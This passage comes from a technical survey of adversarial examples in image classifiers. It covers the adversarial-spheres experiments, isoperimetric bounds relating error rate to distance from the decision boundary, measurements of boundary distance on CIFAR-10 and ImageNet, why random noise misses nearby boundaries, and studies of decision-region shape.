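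This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fitting a finite set of images robustly may be much easier than being robust on new ones. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, for some well-separated classes that a linear classifier can separate, ReLU networks need a size exponential in the dimension to be robust on new data, while much smaller networks can be robust on the training examples. The score that Yang and colleagues construct still exists for such data, but networks of practical size may be unable to compute anything equally robust. The two caps avoid this problem because a linear score is already robust for them.

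Too little training data can also be an obstacle. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct tasks for which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from the available examples. For 50,000 training examples, their inputs have 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number δ for one label and −δ for the other.

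All these inputs have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. Any two different inputs differ in at least one of the first 22 coordinates, which puts them at least 0.43 radians apart. The distance construction therefore gives a continuous score that is accurate and robust to any change smaller than 0.21 radians. A learner can also get perfect accuracy using only the sign of the last coordinate.

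An attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ. The learner then has to know the rule for the other 22 coordinates, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training examples give the label of at most 1.2 per cent of them, and the learner has to guess the rest. No learning method is robustly right on more than about 50.6 per cent of inputs, averaged over all possible rules.

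Most of these rules have no pattern, so the construction is a worst case, and real labels are presumably easier to learn. But Prach and Lampert find a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10. Some directions in the space of pixel values contain only a tiny part of the variation between images. A network given only these directions can classify the images accurately, but a robust classifier cannot use them, because a small perturbation can overwrite the information they contain.

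## Experiments on artificial spheres

Nobody can write down a perfect classifier for photographs, so it is hard to tell which of a trained network's errors are avoidable. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data that a one-line formula can classify perfectly. They also presented the work at a workshop as *Adversarial Spheres*, and later papers use that name for the dataset.

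### Two concentric spheres

Each input has 500 coordinates. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, with all directions equally likely. Each sphere is a copy of S^499. An input's class is the sphere it lies on, so it depends only on the input's length.

A classifier can compare this length with 1.15, which gives a continuous score. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that this classifier stays correct under every change smaller than 0.15, and that no classifier can do better.

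The topological theorems don't imply that a classifier must make errors here, because its decision boundary can lie in the gap between the spheres. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem holds trivially for a classifier that depends only on length, because x and −x have the same length.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million different points. It then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without an error. (They put the error rate below 1 in 10 million, but the test is slightly weaker than that. Even at a rate of 3 in 10 million on one sphere, 10 million points would contain no errors 5 per cent of the time.)

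They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves, starting from random points and taking up to 1,000 small steps in directions that increased the network's loss. After each step they rescaled the point to its original length, and they stopped at the first error. Each error was therefore on the same sphere as its starting point and had the same true class, which makes it an adversarial example in the strict sense of section 1. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, or about 0.18 radians. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

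This 0.18 is a distance along the sphere, while the perfect classifier's 0.15 is the distance an attacker must move straight towards the other sphere to fool it. No movement along a sphere can fool the perfect classifier.

Most planar slices through the centre of the spheres do not show the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to a circle midway between the classes. The network misclassified every point of the outer sphere that lay in a slice along two directions the search had found.

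With fewer than 100 coordinates, the search found no errors. With 100 coordinates, the average distance settled at about 0.7. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors, but the trend fits the volume theorems in section 5.

### Error rate and distance

Gilmer and colleagues use the isoperimetric inequality to bound the average distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest error. Among all error sets of a given volume, a cap has the greatest average distance. Let μ be the share of S^n that the classifier gets wrong, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. A cap of this size starts at a latitude of about z/√n, and most points lie near the equator, so the average distance is at most about z/√n. (This is accurate only for small error rates. At μ = 1/2 it gives zero, while the true average for a half-sphere is about 0.4/√n.)

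| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

A classifier with a 1 per cent error rate has to reduce that rate to about 1.6 in a million to double the distance. The theorem sets no limit on the distance when the error rate is exactly zero.

To compare this bound with practice, they trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million samples and its average distance to the nearest error from 100 searches. The distances were always close to the greatest that the bound allows for the error rate. A few were slightly greater, which can happen because a search may miss the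 nearest error.

This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because they made no errors on a million samples. One of these is the ReLU network with an average distance of 0.18, whose errors seem to be closer than its error rate requires. A cap at that average distance would cover about 3 in 100,000 of the sphere, roughly 100 times the highest error rate that the test makes plausible. Even at that highest rate, a cap would be 0.22 away on average. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that only a lower error rate can make classifiers significantly more robust on these data. This seems right for large gains, but the average distance for their own network could have been about a quarter larger at the same error rate.

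### A network that is almost always right

Gilmer and colleagues also studied a network whose errors they could find by algebra. It computes 1,000 weighted sums of the coordinates, squares them, adds up the squares, and compares the total with a threshold. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its score is

α_1·z_1² + α_2·z_2² + … + α_500·z_500² − 1,

where z_1 to z_500 are the rotated coordinates and a positive score means the outer sphere. The condition for zero error follows directly:

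1. On the inner sphere the squares z_i² add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. At the end of axis i it equals α_i. The network therefore makes errors on the inner sphere exactly when some α_i is greater than 1.
2. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so the network makes errors there exactly when some α_i is below 1/1.69, or about 0.592.
3. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

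The network met this condition when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10^−20, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10^−11.

A network can get away with this because a typical input mixes all 500 coefficients, so those that are too high and those that are too low balance out. Suppose 250 coefficients are 0.45 and 250 are 1.15. Every one of them is wrong, but their average is 0.80, near the middle of the allowed range. To cause an error on the inner sphere, the 250 coordinates with the high coefficients have to supply at least 79 per cent of the squared length. They usually supply about half, and the probability of 79 per cent or more is below 10^−22. Yet a step of about 0.30 radians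 takes a typical point to an error. (Gilmer and colleagues' estimates rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for such rare events. In this example it gives about 2 × 10^−15.)

In another run, the network started with all its coefficients in the correct range. Further training reduced the average loss but pushed coefficients out of the range, and after 1,000 steps the search found adversarial examples again. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, even if it causes errors on points that almost never occur. Training can therefore move a network away from a perfect solution.

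A network can also be too small to avoid errors. With 2,000 coordinates and only 1,000 squared sums, at least 1,000 of the coefficients are zero, so the network must misclassify some points on the outer sphere. Gilmer and colleagues still estimated its error rates at 10^−21 on the inner sphere and 10^−9 on the outer one.

ReLU networks have a different difficulty, because their boundaries consist of flat pieces. Separating the two spheres in 500 dimensions takes at least about 10^42 pieces, according to an argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, because any piece that fits in the gap covers only a tiny fraction of the directions from the center. (Their printed formula gives a larger number because it uses the middle radius of the gap when the proof requires the inner one.) This doesn't rule out a perfect ReLU network, since a single layer of 1,000 units can divide the space into more than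 10^300 regions, each of which can contribute a flat piece.

### Repairing a trained network

Rotating an input preserves its length, so on these data we can remove the errors by averaging the network's output probability over all rotations of the input. The averaged output is continuous and depends only on length. If the original network is confidently right on nearly all of both spheres, the averaged one is right on all of them. This requires knowing the task's symmetry, which nobody knows for photographs.

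Głuch and Urbanke propose a more general repair. They cut the space into cells narrower than the gap between the classes, and give each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. No cell contains data from both classes, so a cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half the data in that cell. The new error rate is therefore at most twice the old one. Inputs far from the edge of their cell are robust, and if the cells are chosen at random, few inputs lie near an edge.

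For the concentric spheres, the distance that this method guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Głuch and Urbanke argue that classifiers with the same error rate can't achieve a much larger distance, but they assume that widening a cap by ε multiplies its area by (1 + ε)^n. Caps of ordinary size grow far more slowly. On S^499, a cap that holds 1 per cent of the sphere has to widen by about 0.047 radians to hold 10 per cent, while their formula gives 0.0046. The best possible distance shrinks only like 1/√n, so the guaranteed distance becomes a smaller fraction of it as the dimension rises.

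### Circles in a larger space

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the concentric spheres "under-sampled", because even 50 million points are very sparse on S^499. To separate lack of data from other causes, they placed two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces of up to 501 dimensions and drew 1,000 training points from each circle. The trained networks became less robust as the number of dimensions grew, although the circles stayed the same and the training points covered them densely.

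They also measured the angle between the adversarial steps and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The table gives the share of steps within 10 degrees of perpendicular, and the same share for random directions in the same space.

| Dimensions of the space | Adversarial steps | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 11% |
| 11 | 97% | 41% |
| 101 | 96% | 92% |
| 501 | 93% | over 99.9% |

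They take the high shares as evidence that attacks leave the data surface at right angles. This is convincing in 2 and 11 dimensions, but not in 501, where almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle and the adversarial steps were slightly less perpendicular than random ones.

Robustness on concentric spheres also depends on how we measure a change to the input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount. With radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against this attacker comes within a Euclidean distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, although a boundary could stay 0.15 away from both spheres. A network trained against one kind of attack may therefore be weak against another even if nothing went wrong in training.

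### Points moved to the other sphere

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) studied why large networks do well on new data. Many explanations rely on *uniform convergence*, a bound on the gap between training error and true error that holds for every classifier the training method might produce. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network on two concentric spheres, then moved each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere. The network classified new random points well but got every moved point wrong.

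The moved points are as evenly distributed as the originals, so they would make an equally typical training set. A bound that covers this network and all typical training sets must allow for a gap of nearly 100 per cent, which makes it useless. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the network's boundary as skewed around the training points, so that the nearest point of the opposite class is on the wrong side.

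Of the definitions in section 1, only the error-region definition counts a moved point as an adversarial example of its training point, because the true class changes between the two points but the network's label does not.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to a single part of the network. If a ReLU network has no constant terms, doubling an input doubles its score, so the label depends only on direction and the network cannot tell the spheres apart. A constant term in the last layer, the *output bias*, lets it use length. They analysed infinitely wide networks, for which the trained score has an exact formula. If x has length r and the moved point x' has length r', then

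f(x') = (r'/r)·f(x) + (1 − r'/r)·B,

where B depends on the training set and the size of the output bias, but not on x. Training makes f equal to 1 at inner training points and −1 at outer ones. For radii of 1 and 1.11, the moved points have these scores:

- An inner training point moved outwards has score 1.11 − 0.11·B. This should be negative, so B has to exceed about 10.1.
- An outer training point moved inwards has score −0.90 + 0.099·B. This should be positive, so B has to exceed about 9.1.

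If the classes are equally common, the accuracy on moved points can therefore only be 0, about 50 or 100 per cent. More training data raise B, which approaches about 19.2 in the averaged version of the problem, so the errors disappear with enough data. A larger output bias also raises B, up to a limit that depends on the training set.

Bachmann and colleagues tested this with 100 coordinates and the same radii. Accuracy jumped at the predicted sample sizes, and a larger output bias removed all the errors without extra data. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units showed the same jumps. They conclude that the effect arises because only length matters in these data and does not carry over directly to other datasets.

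Their test checks one moved point for each training point. It doesn't search the spheres for other errors, so a larger output bias may not remove the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found.

Later work has moved from experiments on particular networks to proofs about trained ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that trained networks of depth two have adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* overstates the original experiment by describing it as showing that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier". The optimal classifier for these data is the threshold at 1.15, which has no adversarial examples within 0.15 of the data.

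### From spheres to images and embeddings

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar theorem could hold for MNIST. They looked for a set that contains 1 per cent of the images but is as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, much smaller than its error rate required. An adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4 per cent but an estimated average distance of 5.0. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller, because attacks can miss the nearest error. Still, adversarial training made the network much more robust without making it more accurate, which can happen only to a limited extent on the spheres.

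The difference comes from the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally in all directions, so every cap of a given volume is equally far from typical points. MNIST images vary mostly along about 100 of their 784 directions. Errors at the far end of a direction in which the images vary a lot are far from most images, but errors along a direction in which they vary little can be both very rare and very close. In one direction of the second kind, Gilmer and colleagues found a set that contained only 0.01 per cent of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set was 0.084.

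The experiments are even less informative about embeddings scaled to unit length. Gilmer and colleagues' two classes differ only in length, so after scaling, both cover the same sphere evenly and no classifier can do better than chance. Classes of unit-length embeddings can differ only in direction, so an artificial test for them would need classes in different parts of a single sphere, like the two caps in section 7.

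## Measurements on trained classifiers and real data

The decision boundary of a trained network has no simple formula, so researchers use attacks to search for it. As in section 8, the distances these attacks find are upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary.

### How far test images are from the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured these distances for CIFAR-10 using two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. They compared an ordinary version of each with one trained against attacks of Euclidean length 0.5. For 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

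The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found no perturbation up to a given length that changed the label. The paper reports these counts multiplied by each network's test accuracy, so they are divided by that accuracy here. The angles assume the image length of 27.7 from section 1. The last column gives a limit for comparison. If the data were spread evenly over S^3071 and a label covered at most half of the sphere, the isoperimetric inequality would allow at most this share of the inputs with that label to be farther than the given distance from any other label.

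| Euclidean length | Angle in radians | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Limit for evenly spread data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 54 | 95 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.009 | 2 | 88 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0 | 72 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0 | 40 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0 | 3 | 0.006% |

The ordinary network is well below the limit at every distance, so the limit doesn't explain why the network is so fragile. The adversarially trained network exceeds the limit at every distance. Part of the excess could come from boundary points that the search missed, but at a distance of 0.5 the search would have had to miss a closer boundary point for about 40 of the 72 images. A more likely explanation is that photographs do not fill the sphere evenly.

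These measurements also put a lower limit on how uneven the data must be. At a length of 1, the inputs that are safe under any one label fill at most 2.3 per cent of the sphere but include 40 per cent of the images, so some class must have a density bound of at least about 18. The three images that are still safe at a length of 2 would raise this to about 950, although so few images are weak evidence. The true bound for photographs almost certainly exceeds both figures by an enormous factor, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out networks much more robust than either of these two.

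Both columns of counts come from the same images and architecture, so the difference between them must come from training. Adversarial training lowered test accuracy from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent. Architecture affected the distances much less than training did. The two ordinary networks had similar distances, and the adversarially trained WideResNet had somewhat larger ones than the adversarially trained ResNet.

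On MNIST the distances were longer. At a distance of 2, about 2 per cent of the images kept their label with ordinary training and about 70 per cent with adversarial training.

These distances support the proximity claim from section 1 for ordinary networks. The error claim depends on whether the altered images still look like their original class, which varies from image to image at a length of around 1. In one of the paper's examples, a perturbation of length 1.12 made the adversarially trained network label a ship as a car, and Paiton and colleagues note that a person might make the same mistake at first glance. In another, a horse was still clearly recognizable after a perturbation of length 1.2. It is hard to imagine a perturbation of length 0.1 changing the true label, yet the ordinary network already failed on almost half the images at that length.

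### How unevenly photographs and embeddings are spread

Distances between CIFAR-10 images, measured by Burfitt and colleagues, also show how far the dataset is from evenly spread data. In high dimensions, independent points spread evenly through a cube are all nearly the same distance apart. For 50,000 such points with 3,072 coordinates, the largest distance between two points would exceed the smallest by only about 14 per cent. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, they found that it exceeds the smallest by about 1,000 per cent, so the farthest pair is 11 times as far apart as the closest. A few near-duplicate photographs could produce much of this ratio by making the smallest distance tiny. Burfitt and colleagues present the result as fairly small by comparing it with 55.4, the length of the cube's diagonal, but a ratio of distances is not comparable to a length.

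For unit-length embeddings, the average squared cosine similarity between pairs is a better check, because a few duplicates hardly affect it. This average is 1/512 if embeddings with 512 coordinates are spread evenly over S^511, and 1/50 if they are spread evenly over only the part of the sphere in a 50-dimensional slice through its centre.

A shared direction also raises the average, and it greatly increases the density bound. If all the embeddings lie within 60 degrees of one direction, they occupy less than one part in 10^33 of S^511, and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees that 90 per cent of a class is misclassified or vulnerable only for perturbations of about 0.55 radians or more. But embeddings that fill this cap evenly are still spread over hundreds of dimensions, so about 99 per cent of them lie within 0.1 radians of a boundary that cuts the cap in half through its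 centre. A huge density bound therefore removes the guarantee without making the embeddings safe, as with the mislabelled caps in section 7.

### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how often random noise pushes ordinary images across a decision boundary that is close to them. They trained networks to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. The CIFAR-10 figures below are medians over several pairs of classes.

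The networks correctly classified 95.8 per cent of test images, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90.0 per cent. For each image on which the attack succeeded, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the successful attack. They counted an image as susceptible if at least one perturbation changed its label.

| Radius of the ball, as a multiple of the attack's length | Share of images with at least one label change |
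|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 41% |

They repeated the largest of these tests on two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images for ResNet-50 and 97 per cent for VGG19. Random noise at ten times the attack's length changed the label of only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of these images, respectively.

The explanation is the same concentration that puts most of a high-dimensional sphere near its equator. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and at distance ε. To cross it, a perturbation needs a component of at least ε in one particular direction. An attacker can put the whole length of the perturbation into that direction. A random perturbation of length δ spreads over all n directions and typically has a component of only δ/√n in any one of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so noise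 has to be about 55 times as long as the best attack before it regularly crosses the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image is on the other side with probability at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this is about 1 in 10 million.

The bound explains the direction of the results, but not their size. With 2,000 tries per image, it allows label changes in at most 0.02 per cent of images at ten times the attack's length, but they occurred in 41 per cent. At five times the length, it allows them in fewer than one image in 10^24, but they occurred in 2.6 per cent. Either the boundaries are not flat on this scale, or the attack did not find the shortest step. The second possibility could account for much of the gap, since a flat boundary would produce label changes in about 41 per cent of images at ten times the attack's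 length if the attack's steps were typically 1.6 times as long as necessary.

Sutton and colleagues also give a model of a whole task in which both observations hold. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are a short distance apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. If the inputs have 3,072 coordinates and the centres are 0.2 apart, the two balls overlap almost entirely as shapes. Yet their volume is so concentrated that the classifier is wrong on at most 1 input in 10 million. All but 1 in 10 million are within 0.2 of the boundary, while random noise of up to that length causes an error with a probability of at most about 1 in 45,000. (The nearest points across the boundary lie where the two balls overlap and either class can occur, so the model is about label changes more than about errors in the strict sense.)

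The gap between random noise and attacks depends on a margin between the data and the boundary. Suppose the data fill a sphere evenly and the boundary is the equator. A step of θ radians in a random direction then changes the label with probability θ/π in every dimension, so a step of 0.1 radians changes the label of about 3 per cent of inputs. Most of these inputs started very close to the equator. If we leave out all inputs within 0.1 radians of it, as in section 7's example of two caps, the same random step practically never changes a label on S^3071. Sutton and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a variant of their model in which the margin shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. In that variant, the probability that random noise crosses the boundary does not vanish.

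Random noise is therefore a poor test for adversarial examples, and it also worked poorly as a defence. When Sutton and colleagues added large random noise to the training images, the networks lost a lot of accuracy and remained nearly as easy to attack.

### The boundary in many directions

A nearby boundary point could be the tip of a thin spike that an attacker has to hit exactly. To check this, Paiton and colleagues took the first perturbation they found for each image and looked for the shortest label-changing perturbation at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions per image.

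The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly from the first direction to the tenth. The ordinary ResNet's boundary was within 0.25 of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. The adversarially trained ResNet's boundary was within 1 of 60 images in the first direction and 19 in the tenth.

A single flat boundary would not produce this result if the first perturbation took the shortest route to it, because every perpendicular direction would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. If the search misses the shortest route, several perpendicular directions can reach the same flat piece, but only within a limit. For a flat piece at distance D that is d_1, d_2 and so on away along the perpendicular directions, the sum of all the (D/d_i)² is at most 1. Ten directions that each reach it within 0.25 therefore require D to be at most 0.08. So around most images, the boundary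 bends, consists of several pieces, or comes even closer than the search found. Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature and found that it bends at every point they examined, though less after adversarial training.

They then measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions in the space spanned by the perpendicular directions. These distances were usually similar to those along the original directions. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large regions rather than thin spikes. The evidence is good for the directions they found, but they left out every random direction in which pixel values went out of range before the label changed. For the ordinary network, this removed up to 60 per cent of the random directions, probably including many with distant boundaries.

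These results are compatible with those for random noise. Fifty directions give an attacker many options, but the image space has 3,072 dimensions, and a random perturbation of the whole image has only about 13 per cent of its length inside a given 50-dimensional space. Most of the noise therefore does little to change the classification.

The perturbations for one image also led to several different wrong labels. Adversarial training made the mix of wrong labels more even for eight of the ten classes with ResNet-50 and for six with WideResNet. An attacker can choose between several labels even if the image is not near a point where many regions meet, like those in sections 3 and 4, because two separate pieces of boundary on different sides of the image are enough.

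### The volume of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues tried to measure the size of the whole boundary. They used Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula for the volume of the points within ε of a smooth surface. For small ε, this volume is about 2ε times the surface's area. So they drew 100,000 random inputs from a region, used a fast one-step attack to test whether the label changes within ε of each one, and took the share of inputs whose label changed as a measure of the boundary's size in that region.

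Burfitt and colleagues measured boundary volume for small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used ten networks for each setting of *dropout*, a technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between the classes usually grew with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. Burfitt and colleagues summarise these results as boundary volume being inversely proportional to accuracy, which is more than the experiments support. They did not compare the volumes with robustness.

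Their attack may change every pixel by up to ε, while Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance. They prove that the ratio of the two distances is nearly the same for almost all flat boundaries with random orientation, and put it at about 0.80. This value can't be right, because the Euclidean length of a change is never smaller than its largest pixel change. The proof omits a factor of √n, and including it gives a ratio of about 44 for CIFAR-10. The error doesn't affect comparisons between networks, but it changes the Euclidean distance that a given ε corresponds to. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ε was 0.0025, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.11. That is close to the typical distance between test images and the decision boundary of Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network.

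The inputs near the training images, however, were training images with every pixel value changed at random by up to 0.05 or 0.2. Even at 0.05, a typical input is 1.6 away from the original photograph. The measurement therefore describes the surroundings of noisy photographs rather than the original ones.

The volume theorems in section 5 concern the share of the whole input space that lies near the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues measured this share too, but left the results out of their comparison because they were too noisy. Far from the training images, their networks' scores were often so flat that the attack had no direction to follow.

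### Decision regions without holes

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, studied the shape of decision regions. A region is *simply connected* if it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc is simply connected, but a flat ring is not, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point. Earlier researchers had found that nearly straight paths often connect images with the same label without crossing the boundary. This suggests that regions are in one piece but does not show whether they have holes.

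For each loop, Swaminathan and Akgün took four images with the same predicted label and joined them by four paths on which the label stays the same. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface:

1. Blend the four corner images to get a first surface, and check the label at a grid of points on it.
2. Where the check fails, divide the surface into four smaller patches and move any new corner with the wrong label back into the region.
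3. Repeat until every patch passes the grid check or is so small that only its four corners need checking. The size limit is half a brightness level per pixel, on the usual scale of 256 levels.

The procedure filled all 6,000 loops tested on ImageNet networks, 1,000 on each of six networks. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. The random networks' scores had to be adjusted because these networks otherwise gave nearly every image the same label, so training may not be the only cause of the difference. In a control test on an artificial region with a known hole, the procedure correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least the size limit, but it missed holes with half that radius or less.

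This is good evidence against large holes of the kind that block loops, but it has little bearing on adversarial examples because the size limit is about as large as an attack. The limit of half a brightness level per pixel is a Euclidean distance of about 0.11 on CIFAR-100 and 0.76 on ImageNet. A surface can therefore pass the test while crossing pockets of another label as wide as the typical distance to the boundary in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two finished surfaces more closely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that had passed because of their size.

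Second, even perfect resolution would not reveal most pockets. In three or more dimensions, a surface that fills a loop can go around a small ball. We could scatter millions of tiny balls with wrong labels through a region, so that every input has an error nearby, and the rest of the region would still be simply connected as long as the balls do not touch. To prevent a loop from being filled, a hole has to extend through the space in all but two dimensions, as a line does in ordinary space.

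Whether a region is simply connected also does not determine how far its inputs are from the boundary. On S^2, the band of inputs with |x_3| < 1/2 is not simply connected, because a loop around the band cannot shrink to a point inside it, but the inputs on the equator are 0.52 radians from the boundary. A half-sphere of S^3071 is simply connected, yet nearly all of it is within 0.05 radians of the boundary. Swaminathan and Akgün themselves note that a boundary can pass close to images while the region remains connected.

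### A near boundary and an attack that finds it

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a general theory on the distinction between whether the boundary is near and whether an attack reaches it. The proximity claim from section 1 concerns whether the boundary is near, and Huang calls the share of the data that is vulnerable at a given distance, or budget, the *vulnerable mass*. Whether an attack reaches the boundary also depends on the attack procedure and on what it can observe, such as labels, scores or gradients. Huang compares this to the difference in computer science between a problem having a solution and a particular method finding it.

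For the first question, Huang calculates how quickly the vulnerable mass grows with the budget. Suppose the data form an m-dimensional surface and, near some part of it, the distance to the boundary stays the same in d directions and grows like the β-th power of the distance moved in the others. Increasing the budget by a small amount t then adds vulnerable mass that grows like t^((m − d)/β). Where the boundary runs evenly alongside the data, the distance to it changes in only one direction, so d = m − 1 and β = 1, and the additional mass is proportional to t. Around a single exposed point of 50-dimensional data, with d = 0 and β = 1, it grows like t^50. Almost no data are vulnerable at first, but doubling t multiplies the additional mass by about 10^15, so a network can look safe at one budget and fail at a slightly larger one.

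The second question can have different answers for two classifiers that assign identical labels. Suppose label A has score x_1 on S^3071 and label B has score 0. If we replace A's score with tanh(1000·x_1), every input keeps its label and nearly all inputs remain within 0.05 radians of the boundary. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the new score is exactly 1 or −1 for about 60 per cent of inputs. The computed gradient at those inputs is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient does not move. An attack that uses only labels, such as the halving search from section 2, is not affected.

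The same caution applies to the measurements above, since an attack may fail only because it used random noise or followed a vanishing gradient. The 40 images that withstood perturbations of length 1 are not covered by a guarantee like the Lipschitz bound in section 1, so a better attack could still reduce that count.
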